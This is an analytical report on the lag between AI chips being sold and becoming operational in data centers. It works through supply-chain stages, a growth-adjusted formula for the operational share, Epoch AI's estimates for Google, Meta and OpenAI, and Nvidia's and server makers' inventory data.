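# The Lag Between Shipping AI Chips and Switching Them On in Data Centers

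## From a chip's sale to a running machine

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial-intelligence models. They run in data centers, often with tens of thousands of chips at one site. Nvidia, the largest seller, counts a chip as sold once it has delivered the hardware to a customer, often a manufacturer that still has to build the chip into a server. The deployment lag is the time between the day the vendor books the sale as revenue and the day the chip becomes operational, which can be weeks or months later. A chip is operational when it is installed in a data center with power and cooling switched on, has passed its tests and is available for work.

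Many public estimates of how much AI computing power exists are based on sales, so they include chips that have been sold but aren't running yet. The length of this delay is not well known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), but notes that detailed evidence is lacking.

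Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work, divided by that of one Nvidia H100 (1,979 trillion operations per second). Epoch AI counts 110,000 of the GPUs (Nvidia's term for its AI chips) in Nvidia's GB300 systems as about 278,000 H100e, or 2.5 each. Because the unit is based on the speed in a chip's specifications, a GPU's H100e value is the same whether or not it has been installed.

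Data center companies tend to give their capacity in megawatts instead. The figure that corresponds to chips is IT power, the peak electrical draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 server draws 1,944 watts per GPU and adds a median of 14% for other computing equipment, though this allowance is uncertain. That comes to about 160 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, so a megawatt of IT power is enough for six racks, or some 1,100 H100e.

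### From package to first paid work

Work on a GPU for a GB300 system starts well before the sale, but the lag doesn't include this production time. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists TSMC and Samsung as the foundries that make its silicon wafers and CoWoS as its packaging technology, which joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry completes the wafer about ten weeks before the chip ships, and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships. The lag also excludes Nvidia's unsold stock, as do sales counts. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost.

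The finished package goes onto a board. Each board in the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, carries two GPUs and one Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia went back to the GB200's board design for the GB300 to get it out faster, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*. Contractors such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's products. Nvidia still owns the chip while they hold it, so any delay from a faulty board or a missing part comes before the sale.

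Nvidia then delivers the chip and books the revenue. The buyer may be the company that will run the chip, but often it is a server maker, which builds chips into servers and racks, either to a customer's design or under its own brand. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its filing for fiscal year 2026, includes distributors and such manufacturers among the company's direct customers. It also estimates that 76% of Nvidia's data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe, so the Taiwanese customers were intermediaries for most of that hardware. Foxconn can be both Nvidia's contractor and the rack builder that buys the chip, so a chip may change owners without traveling far.

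The lag starts once the server maker both owns and holds the chip. The chip is then part of the channel inventory, which is the chips and servers held by server makers, distributors and other intermediaries. Workers fit two boards into a flat drawer called a compute tray, which is the server itself. The next step is rack integration, in which workers assemble servers, switches, cabling, power and cooling parts into one rack and test it. Nvidia's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* lists 18 compute trays, 9 trays of switches that link the GPUs to one another, and 8 power shelves in the standard GB300 rack, the NVL72. Because the rack works as one machine, a shortage of switch trays or cooling parts can leave 72 functional GPUs idle.

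Server makers test their machines before shipping them. Supermicro advertises burn-in tests (long runs under heavy load) on whole clusters of racks, and says the customer then only has to connect power, networking and liquid cooling and start the machines. However, Tom's Hardware, citing the trade paper DigiTimes, reported that quick-connect fittings in the GB200's cooling systems tended to leak despite factory stress tests, and that data center operators responded with extensive leak testing and localized shutdowns.

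The rack then travels to the operator, the company that runs the data center. The sales contract sets when ownership passes, and from that point the operator owns a machine it cannot yet use. If the hall is ready, the rack goes straight in. Otherwise it waits in a warehouse or elsewhere on the site. Some of this waiting is deliberate. Epoch AI notes that customers may for a while buy chips they cannot install, to secure future supply.

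Placing the rack requires a powered shell, a finished data center building with power and cooling ready for racks. A building that was adequate a few years ago may not qualify, because newer racks draw more power. SemiAnalysis puts the draw at up to 12 kilowatts for a rack of general-purpose servers, about 40 for a dense air-cooled rack of H100s and about 120 for a GB200 NVL72. Lenovo, another server maker, says liquid removes 118 kilowatts of heat from its GB300 rack and air removes 18, so the hall needs both kinds of cooling. Technicians must also connect the rack to more than one network. ServeTheHome, a trade publication, describes separate hardware for traffic among GPUs and for traffic to storage and outside services. A late grid connection or an unfinished cooling plant stops the rack at this stage.

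Once current and coolant flow, the chip is energized but not yet operational. Installers first update the firmware, the low-level software inside each component, in a prescribed order, cutting and restoring power between stages. The next step is acceptance testing, which Nvidia describes in a guide to its test software. The tests begin by checking every server's processors, memory, storage, network connections and software. Benchmarks and a burn-in of the whole rack follow, then tests across several racks, first of the network links and then of sustained performance. Finally, the cluster runs a language model on mock data.

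Tests of a single rack have a default time limit of four hours, which the operator can change. Testing itself is quick, so the weeks that some installations spend at this stage more likely go into repairs. Nvidia recommends rerunning the complete test job after a hardware replacement, and multi-rack tests have to wait for the neighboring racks.

Nvidia's checklist ends with several sign-offs, the last for a system "officially handed over for production use". The user may be another division of the operator or an outside tenant. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest users of AI chips, but their cloud partners own almost all of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. The operator usually still owns the GPU when it starts its first paid job.

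### Which date counts as deployment

Companies and reporters use "deployed" for almost any of these steps. When Dell announced the delivery of the first GB300 NVL72 to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, it wrote that the rack "will be fully assembled, tested and deployed" in the United States. Tom's Hardware described the systems as already deployed in its headline about the same event. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI points out could mean operational or merely delivered.

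How much the choice of date matters is easiest to see with an invented GB300:

| Event | Date | Weeks since the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia delivers the board to a server maker (revenue booked) | January 20, 2026 | 0 |
| The server maker ships the tested rack | February 24 | 5 |
| The rack reaches the operator's warehouse (delivered) | March 10 | 7 |
| The rack stands cabled in the data hall (installed) | April 7 | 11 |
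| Power and cooling are on (energized) | April 21 | 13 |
| The rack passes its tests (accepted) | May 5 | 15 |
| A customer's first paid job starts (earning) | May 19 | 17 |

This chip's deployment lag, from booking to acceptance, is 15 weeks. CoreWeave has described its own delay as the time between delivery and monetization, which here would be 10 weeks. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, Microsoft said it had cut a different interval, printed in the official transcript as "dock-to-lead times", by nearly 20% for new GPUs. It did not give the length in days. If that interval runs from the loading dock to acceptance, it covers 8 of the 15 weeks in the example, and a 20% cut would save about 11 days, or a tenth of the whole lag.

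Quarterly accounts distort the lag further. Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 ended in late January, so the hypothetical sale falls in the last quarter of that year, while the acceptance on May 5 falls in the second quarter of the next. Someone who compares only the quarters will see a gap of two quarters, or six months, when the actual lag was three and a half months.

Acceptance is the sensible end point for measuring how much computing power is available, but the other dates appear in different records. An electricity meter registers the rack from April 21, and a company that rents out GPUs, as CoreWeave does, starts earning revenue from it on May 19. Google or Meta may never bill a customer for a GPU it keeps for its own products.

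### Stock, assembly and unready sites

Epoch AI names two main sources of lag, server assembly and installation in the data center. This report counts stock as a third, because chips also sit with intermediaries and customers while nobody is working on them. It therefore groups the causes of delay into stock, assembly, and sites that are not ready.

Assembly problems can appear late. Overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with the GB300. Unready sites can also cause delays. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because construction of some of its data centers was behind schedule, Fortune (2025) reported.

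In practice the groups overlap, and it is easier to find out where a chip is than why it is there. A warehouse full of racks looks like surplus stock, but the racks may be there because a data hall has no electricity. A server maker's inventory may grow because its customer's building is late.

The point from which the lag is measured can also change. Tom's Hardware, citing the bank JP Morgan, described a plan for Nvidia to supply complete compute trays for its next generation, Vera Rubin, leaving server makers only the rack-level work. More of the assembly would then happen before the sale, so the measured lag could shrink even if no chip started work sooner.

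### Idle chips and retired chips

Low utilization is different from lag. Suppose a company has bought 1,000 GPUs of one type, of which 750 are operational and 450 are busy at a typical moment. Its operational share, defined as operational compute divided by all compute sold so far, is 75%. Its utilization is 60%, because utilization is the share of operational chips that are busy. The company needs more customers or better scheduling to use the 300 idle GPUs, and parts, tests or a building to switch on the other 250.

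Claims about chips in service are often mistaken for claims about all chips sold. On the call for the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia's management described its installed base as fully utilized, according to a summary by VectorShift. Even if accurate, that description covers only chips already in service and doesn't show how many sold chips had yet to be switched on.

Retirement also widens the gap between total chips sold and total chips running. Cumulative sales never fall, but chips break down or become too old to be worth the electricity they use. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years. A chip that goes back for repair after failing its acceptance tests has a longer lag, but one that fails after two years of service leaves the fleet without changing its lag. The operational share is not corrected for retirement, so a retired chip is removed from operational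 compute but still counted in the total sold, as if it had yet to start. This causes little error while most of the stock is young, although the first H100s, which Nvidia shipped in late 2022, are now about four years old.

### Why estimates start from sales

Outsiders start with sales because vendors publish their revenue every quarter. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the second quarter of its fiscal year 2027. To estimate the number of chips sold, Epoch AI splits computing hardware revenue among chip types, based partly on executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each share by an estimated price.

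Epoch AI's modeled shipment figures are fairly close to Nvidia's own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that, excluding sales to China, the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the GB300) through October 2025. Epoch AI's model had produced 4.3 million for Hopper, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, about 15% too low.

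Almost nobody publishes a comparable count of chips in operation. Companies that disclose their own capacity mostly report it in units of power. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reported 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity as of March 31, 2026. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI believes, but is not certain, that this figure refers to IT power, and converts it to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025.

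## How a delay turns into an overcount

Converting sold compute into operational compute requires knowing the lag and how fast the stock of sold compute has been growing. If every chip starts running exactly three months after its sale, the chips running on December 31 are those sold by September 30, and none of the chips sold in the last quarter are running yet. AI chip sales have grown so quickly that at the end of 2025 the latest quarter accounted for about a fifth of all the AI compute ever sold. If vendors had instead sold the same amount every quarter for ten years, the latest quarter would be a fortieth of the total, and an estimate could safely ignore it.

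### The basic relation

Let S(t) be all the compute sold up to time t, and let L be the lag in years. If every chip has the same lag, operational compute at time t equals the compute sold by time t − L:

O(t) = S(t − L)

Now suppose the sold stock multiplies by a factor G every year. Going back L years means dividing by G^L, so

operational share = O(t) / S(t) = G^(−L)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the global stock grew about threefold in 2025. With G = 3, the operational share is 3^(−0.25) = 0.76 for a lag of one quarter and 3^(−0.5) = 0.58 for a lag of two. Counting every sold chip as running therefore overstates operational compute by G^L − 1, which is 32% for the one-quarter lag and 73% for the two-quarter lag. These percentages are larger than the shares of compute still waiting (24% and 42%) because they divide the same gap by operational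 compute, which is smaller than the total sold.

The operational share for other growth rates and lags is as follows:

| Yearly growth of the sold stock (G) | Lag of half a quarter | One quarter | Two quarters | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The operational share depends as much on the growth rate as on the lag. A stock that doubles every year with a two-quarter lag has the same share, 0.71, as one that quadruples every year with a one-quarter lag.

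G is the growth of the total stock of compute sold, which can differ from the growth of quarterly sales. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023 that Epoch AI puts at roughly sixfold. After such a surge, the stock grows faster than sales for a while because little compute had been sold before it. In 2025 vendors sold 2.7 times as much compute as in 2024, but the stock tripled. If they sell 2.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold, and a one-quarter lag will leave 78% of it running, compared with 76% when the stock triples.

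Even if the share of compute waiting to be switched on stays constant, the amount waiting rises as the total stock grows. With a one-quarter lag and a stock that triples in a year from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e, the compute sold but not yet running grows from 1.6 million to 4.8 million H100e, although no chip waits longer than before. Steady growth alone enlarges the backlog, so a larger backlog isn't by itself evidence that installation has slowed.

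Neither the formula nor Epoch AI's sales totals subtract retired chips, but with threefold annual growth, chips more than three years old make up only 1/27 of all the compute sold, or about 4%.

### The totals for the end of 2025

With actual sales data, one can look up how much vendors had sold one lag earlier instead of assuming a constant G. Epoch AI does this for the end of 2025. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by then and about 16 million by the end of September, so with a one-quarter lag, about 16 million were operational. With a two-quarter lag, the figure drops to about 12 million. Counting everything sold as running would overcount by 4 million H100e (25%) with the one-quarter lag and by 8 million (67%) with the two-quarter lag.

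These figures imply operational shares of 0.80 and 0.60, slightly above the 0.76 and 0.58 from the formula. Some of the difference comes from rounding, and the rest from how sales were spread over the year. If the rounded totals are taken at face value, vendors sold about 4 million H100e in each of the last two quarters, while a steady tripling would have required about 3.6 million and then 4.8 million.

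The choice of total also changes the leading AI developers' shares of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, 1.74 million H100e, is based on the electrical capacity OpenAI was using, so it counts only chips that were already running. That is 9% of all compute sold, but 11% of operational compute with a one-quarter lag and 15% with a two-quarter lag. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic at 1.19 million H100e and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, at 615,000. Together the three developers had 18% of sold compute, but 22% of operational compute with a one-quarter lag and 30% with a two-quarter lag.

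That difference affects forecasts of how long the leading developers could keep outgrowing the industry. Epoch AI imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and that their share grows by a third each year, which would bring it to about 80% within five years. Lengthening the assumed lag from one quarter to two cuts the estimated world total from 16 million to 12 million H100e, which raises their starting share by a third. That equals one year's growth in this scenario, so with the longer of these two plausible lags, they would reach 80% a year earlier.

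### Epoch AI's model for Google and Meta

Google and Meta own most of the chips they use and don't publish their operational capacity, so any estimate of it has to start from purchases. In its September 2026 model, Epoch AI represents the lag as a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with an assumed 5% chance that the lag is shorter than half a quarter and a 5% chance that it is longer than two quarters. This range is based on the installation times that CoreWeave has disclosed, with some allowance for time spent at server makers. It represents uncertainty about one typical lag, not how the wait varies from chip to chip.

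The model then compares what each company owned one lag earlier with what it owned at the end of the year. Its results, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

| Company and date | Compute owned (million H100e) | Operational share | Operational compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2024 | 1.36 (1.09–1.71) | 0.71 (0.51–0.85) | 0.96 (0.65–1.29) |
| Google, end of 2025 | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 0.69 (0.55–0.88) | 3.42 (2.62–4.55) |
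| Meta, end of 2024 | 0.83 (0.66–1.05) | 0.68 (0.47–0.84) | 0.56 (0.37–0.78) |
| Meta, end of 2025 | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 0.74 (0.62–0.91) | 1.72 (1.31–2.29) |

The input for Meta's 2025 share is 0.75, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.90. The published run gives 0.74 because the model samples at random.

Google's share for 2025 is lower than Meta's, although the assumed lag is the same. Google's stock grew 3.7-fold that year and Meta's 2.8-fold, so a larger fraction of Google's chips were recent purchases. The simple formula gives 0.72 for Google and 0.77 for Meta. The model's values are a little lower for both companies, as expected if their purchases were concentrated late in the year.

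The correction lowers the estimate for Google by 1.56 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole fleet. It is also the larger source of uncertainty in Google's result. The top of the interval for Google's owned compute is 1.4 times the bottom, while the top of the interval for its operational share is 1.6 times the bottom. For Meta, both ratios are about 1.5.

Without the correction for the delay, the ranking of developers would change. Epoch AI assigns 46% of Google's operational compute to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, or 1.58 million H100e, slightly less than OpenAI has. Taking 46% of all the compute Google owned would instead give 2.3 million, well ahead of OpenAI. Meta Superintelligence Labs would rise from about 1.0 million to 1.3 million H100e and overtake Anthropic. Neither ranking is firm because the intervals are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 million to 2.5 million.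 But comparing Google's purchases with OpenAI's operational compute is biased toward Google.

The model uses the same lag for Nvidia systems and for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself and buys through the chip company Broadcom. This is a weak point because the evidence from CoreWeave concerns Nvidia systems, while TPUs make up three quarters of Google's compute. Google may well install its own chips faster or slower than CoreWeave installs Nvidia's, and Epoch AI cites no evidence showing which.

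Estimates of chips sold also change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes an update that raised the estimated compute of all TPUs by 36%, mainly because the newer and faster models had entered production sooner than previously assumed. This increase is about as large as the reduction from correcting Google's total for the lag.

### When some chips wait longer than others

Using a single lag for every chip is a simplification. Some chips may start work within days while others sit in a warehouse for a year. If the distribution of lags stays the same over time, the operational share is the average of G^(−L) over all the chips, each with its own lag L. This average generally differs from G^(−L) calculated with the average lag.

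In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two thirds of chips wait in storage for a year and the rest go into service almost immediately. If the total stock sold triples each year (G = 3), the chips that go into service immediately make up 1/3 of the stock sold to date. The delayed chips now in service are two thirds of the stock sold by a year ago, which adds 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22. The operational share is therefore 0.56, compared with 0.33 if every chip had waited a year.

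The median wait in this example is one year, so an analyst who applied it to the whole stock would miss two fifths of the running compute. The mean wait of eight months gives a closer estimate, but the operational share comes out at 0.48 instead of 0.56. A single lag would have to be about six and a half months to give 0.56. Prompt chips are a third of the chips sold but 60% of the operational fleet, because the stock is growing and they include chips from the latest and largest rounds of sales.

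The median can also give too high a share. Suppose 80% of chips wait two months and 20% wait a year, which may be closer to an industry where most installations go smoothly and some buildings are late. The median wait of two months gives an operational share of 0.83, but the true share is 0.73 because the median doesn't reflect the long delays. The mean wait of four months gives 0.69. When waits differ and the stock is growing, the mean always gives too low a share, while the median can give too high or too low a share depending on how the waits are distributed.

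The typical installation time an operator reports is close to a median, while a report of chips stuck in a warehouse describes the tail. To use the formula, one would also need to know what fraction of chips falls into each group.

### What a changing lag does to growth

A constant lag lowers the level of operational compute but doesn't change its growth rate. Operational compute follows the same curve as sold compute, a quarter later. If operational compute is always 76% of sold compute, and sold compute triples, operational compute triples too.

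The lag affects the growth rate of operational compute only while the lag is changing. Suppose it lengthens from one quarter to two over a year in which the sold stock triples from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e. The running share falls from 76% of the stock, or 5.1 million H100e, to 58%, or 11.5 million. Operational compute has therefore grown by a factor of 2.3, less than the factor of 3 implied by vendors' sales. In general the factor is G^(1 − ΔL), where G is the sold stock's growth factor over the year and ΔL is the change in the lag, measured in years. Here it is 3^0.75 = 2.28.

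A shortening lag has the opposite effect. If the lag falls from two quarters to one, threefold growth becomes 3^1.25, or about 3.9-fold. Once the lag stops changing, growth again matches the growth in sales.

Something like this probably happened in 2025. Epoch AI infers that the ratio of deployed to sold compute was unusually low in the first half of the year, when overheating GB200 racks delayed installations. Operational compute would have grown more slowly than sales during those months and faster afterwards, as operators worked through the backlog. But Epoch AI argues that a lag can't lengthen forever, because operators who can't install chips should eventually buy fewer of them.

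### An older mix of chips

The chips not yet switched on are the newest ones, so older models make up a larger share of operational chips than of chips sold. Suppose a vendor switched from selling one generation to selling only the next six months ago, and its cumulative compute sold triples each year. The new generation makes up 42% of the compute sold. It makes up 24% of operational compute with a one-quarter lag, and none with a two-quarter lag.

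Nvidia's actual changeover was more gradual but still fast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data puts Blackwell at about a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025, and Nvidia put it at nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the next quarter. The B300, the GPU in GB300 systems, first shipped in mid-2025. With a two-quarter lag, hardly any would have been running at the end of that year.

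The lag affects even estimates that start from electricity. To convert OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into H100e, Epoch AI has to guess which chips use the power. It assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales one lag earlier. A longer lag therefore implies older chips, which provide fewer H100e from the same power: a megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100e in H100s or about 1,210 H100e in GB200s. Uncertainty about the lag alone makes the estimated compute per megawatt in OpenAI's fleet range from 0.83 to 1.16 times its central value.

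For the same reason, the chips waiting to start need less electricity per H100e than the chips already running. In the example of the abrupt changeover from the H100 to the GB200, the average operational H100e draws about 10% more power than the average sold H100e at a one-quarter lag. An analyst who subtracts the waiting compute but estimates electricity use from the mix of chips sold will get too low a figure.

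### Correcting the same figure twice

Subtracting a lag makes sense only if the original figure is a count of chips sold. Some published totals combine sources that count different things, and may include chips that are already running.

Amazon's Trainium2 is the clearest case. Amazon said 1.4 million chips had "landed", which Epoch AI thinks more likely means operational than merely delivered, because Amazon also described them as fully subscribed. If so, the figure leaves out chips that were delivered but not yet running. But Amazon published it on February 5, 2026, so it probably also includes chips that arrived after New Year. Since the first error would make the figure too low and the second too high, Epoch AI uses 1.4 million as its estimate of chips delivered by the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

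If those chips were running, a further lag correction would wrongly remove some of them. Epoch AI dates about 650,000 of them to the second half of 2025. A three-month correction would therefore remove roughly a third of a million chips (220,000 H100e), about a quarter of the Trainium2 fleet.

An older estimate had the same ambiguity. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. The estimate started with about 1.3 million chips in two large Amazon data centers, based on satellite images and Amazon's statements, and assumed that these were about half of the total. Although the dataset covers sales, this figure was largely a scaled-up count of installed chips. It fell by 44% after Amazon's later disclosure, more than any plausible correction for the lag would have changed it.

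Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners bases xAI's holdings on the capacity operating in xAI's data centers, but bases the holdings of Microsoft, Meta and others on shares of Nvidia's revenue. xAI's total therefore already excludes chips it had bought but not yet switched on. Those chips fall into the category for other owners, where Epoch AI puts whatever it cannot assign. Applying a lag to every company in the dataset would correct xAI twice.

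Epoch AI is unsure whether its sources count sold or deployed chips for two groups, Trainium2 and the Chinese company Huawei's AI chips. Together they come to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If all of them were already running, the estimate of worldwide operational compute that assumes a one-quarter delay would be too low by only about 0.3 million H100e, or 2%, though the error for Amazon alone could be much larger.

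### How sold chips become running chips in print

Epoch AI says that its sales database aims to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation or use, but not necessarily online. People who cite the totals tend to omit this qualification, as does Epoch AI in its own summaries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* called the sum of all sales "cumulative global AI compute capacity", put it at more than 15 million H100e, and said the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* then reported that global computing capacity exceeded 15 million H100e and that the hardware "requires" over 10 gigawatts. A reader could easily take this to mean that the chips were running and using that much power.

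The 10-gigawatt figure, like the 15 million, is based on chip sales. Epoch AI calculates figures like this by multiplying the number of chips sold by the maximum power each is designed to handle, so a chip in a warehouse adds as much to the total as one running at full load.

Other sources go further and present chips sold as chips installed. The documentation for GDELT Cloud, a data service that redistributes Epoch AI's sales estimates, describes them as "installed compute". *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki page from EA Crux Project, lists about 4 million H100e as "deployed globally" in mid-2024, and its next sentence defines the number as cumulative sales.

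The 15 million figure happened to be a fair estimate of running compute when Epoch AI published it in January 2026. Nvidia's accounts went only as far as October 2025, so much of the total was already about a quarter old. This put it close to the 16 million H100e that a one-quarter lag gives for the end of December. Delays in financial reporting can hide the deployment lag in this way until the missing quarter is reported. The later total of 20 million for the same date has no reporting delay to offset the lag.

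Counting shipped chips as operational distorts growth rates less than levels. Epoch AI estimates, again from sales, that "total available computing capacity" has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That rate would also apply to operational compute if the lag was about as long at the end of the period as at the beginning.

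## What chipmakers' and server makers' accounts show

Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers publish their inventories every quarter, so the lag may show up in their accounts. Time in a server maker's inventory counts toward the lag, but time in Nvidia's does not, because Nvidia hasn't sold those chips yet.

### When Nvidia books a sale, and to whom

Delivery determines the date of the sale. An older statement of Nvidia's policy, *Revenue Recognition*, treats shipment as delivery if ownership and the risk of loss have passed to the customer. The test does not depend on whether the buyer has a rack, a building or electricity for the chip.

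The date of payment is a poor substitute for the date a chip is switched on. Nvidia (2026) says in its report for the quarter ended July 26, 2026, that payment is generally due shortly after delivery. But it has given some customers with investment-grade credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay, to help them with large data center projects. Other customers pay early, and Nvidia held $2.8 billion of advances in July, up from $160 million in January. Unpaid invoices rose 64% in the same six months, to $63.1 billion, or about 60 days of sales. That could mean more buyers are waiting for their data centers to earn money before they pay, but chips may already be running before they are paid for, or still be in storage afterward.

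Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from a few direct customers, which can be server makers as well as data center operators. In fiscal 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue and another for 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). In July 2026, five direct customers owed 70% of Nvidia's unpaid invoices. A delay at one large server maker could therefore affect a noticeable share of the chips Nvidia sells.

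Even chips sold directly to a cloud company may go to another firm before they reach a data center. Nvidia notes that some direct customers hire outside firms to finish building their systems. Other companies assemble most Nvidia servers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia itself brought in only about 20% of its data center revenue. When another company assembles the servers, it does so after Nvidia's sale, so the assembly time counts toward the lag.

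Nvidia now breaks down its revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, which gives a rough view of how much hardware passes through Taiwanese server makers:

| Customer headquarters | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.6 billion | $7.9 billion |
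| Other | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Total | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion |

Revenue from Taiwanese customers grew by more than total revenue between the two quarters, and their share rose from 15% to 28%. This may be because more hardware went to server makers for assembly, which would lengthen the average lag. But a cloud company may also have let its server maker buy the chips instead of buying them itself and sending them there, which would change who bought the chips but not how long the rack took to build. The revenue figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

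Chips can also end up outside the country where the buyer is headquartered. Customers headquartered in China bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia products in the later quarter, although shipments of the H200, the Hopper chip the US government had licensed for sale to China, made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which arranges their production, so the chips' first buyer is also their operator. Google owns them during any assembly or storage after the sale, and they need not appear in an independent server maker's inventory. AMD's sales channels are more like Nvidia's. Epoch AI uses changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to estimate how many chips each has made but not yet sold. It doesn't do this for Google or Amazon, because outside partners make their chips and their own inventories are uninformative.

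### Inventory days

Inventory days convert a stock of goods into a length of time:

inventory days = inventory / cost of sales × days in the period

The formula uses the cost of sales instead of revenue because companies value their inventory at cost. Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory on July 26, 2026, and the goods it sold during the preceding 91 days had cost it $24.1 billion. That gives 31.6 / 24.1 × 91, or about 119 days. Its inventory consisted of:

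| Stage | January 25, 2026 | July 26, 2026 | Inventory days in July (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion | 43 |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 51 |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion | 26 |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion | 119 |

All 119 days come before the deployment lag, because Nvidia still owned everything in the table. Adding them to a three-month installation time would more than double the lag by including manufacturing time.

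Total inventory grew by almost half in six months, but three quarters of the growth was in raw materials, and finished goods fell by 22%. The increase was therefore not a build-up of unsold finished chips. Inventory also hadn't grown relative to sales over a longer period. Game Industry Library gives Nvidia's inventory in October 2025 as $19.8 billion. Nvidia's revenue and gross margin for that quarter imply a cost of sales of about $15.2 billion, which again gives 119 days of inventory.

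The standard formula overstates how long inventory lasts at a company growing this quickly, because it compares inventory held for future sales with the cost of past sales. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, which implies a cost of sales of about $29.2 billion. At that rate, the July inventory would have lasted 98 days instead of the 119 given by the standard formula. The following quarter will have 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so its calculation should use 98 days instead of 91.

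Some finished chips stay in stock for much longer than average. Epoch AI generally assumes that Nvidia sells its finished goods within about a quarter, but cites a Reuters report that the company held roughly 700,000 H200s (about 700,000 H100e) at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. A count based on sales correctly leaves these chips out, unlike one based on production. Trade restrictions kept them in stock, so they are not evidence of a shortage of data centers.

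### What a server maker's inventory can show

Inventory days are more useful for server makers because they own the chips after Nvidia sells them. Suppose a server maker sells servers that cost it $18 billion during a 91-day quarter and ends the quarter with $9 billion of inventory. It has about 45 inventory days. If its chips stay in stock as long as its other goods, their time in stock makes up half of a one-quarter lag, leaving about 45 days for transport, installation and tests.

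That calculation also implies a limit on how long rack integration usually takes. The shortest lag Epoch AI allows for is half a quarter, or about 45 days, which has to cover both assembly and installation. If server makers typically kept chips for more than six weeks, that lower bound would be too short for any chip that passed through them.

A group of server makers affects the average lag only in proportion to the share of hardware it handles. Taiwanese customers accounted for 28% of Nvidia's revenue in May–July 2026. If they held each purchase for five weeks, they would add about 10 days to the average lag across all of Nvidia's sales, and if they held it for a whole quarter, about 25 days. Assembly probably adds more than this, because the Taiwanese share excludes Dell and Supermicro, which have their headquarters in the United States. On the other hand, some of the Taiwanese purchases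 were for graphics cards and other products that never enter an AI data center.

The same revenue figure roughly indicates how many chips could be in the Taiwanese channel. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia receives $38,000 to $49,000 per GPU in a GB300 system, excluding most networking equipment. At those prices, the $27 billion would cover 550,000 to 710,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 to 1.8 million H100e, if all of it was for GB300 hardware. Server makers would have held fewer at the end of July if they had already shipped some racks, but more if they also had chips from earlier quarters.

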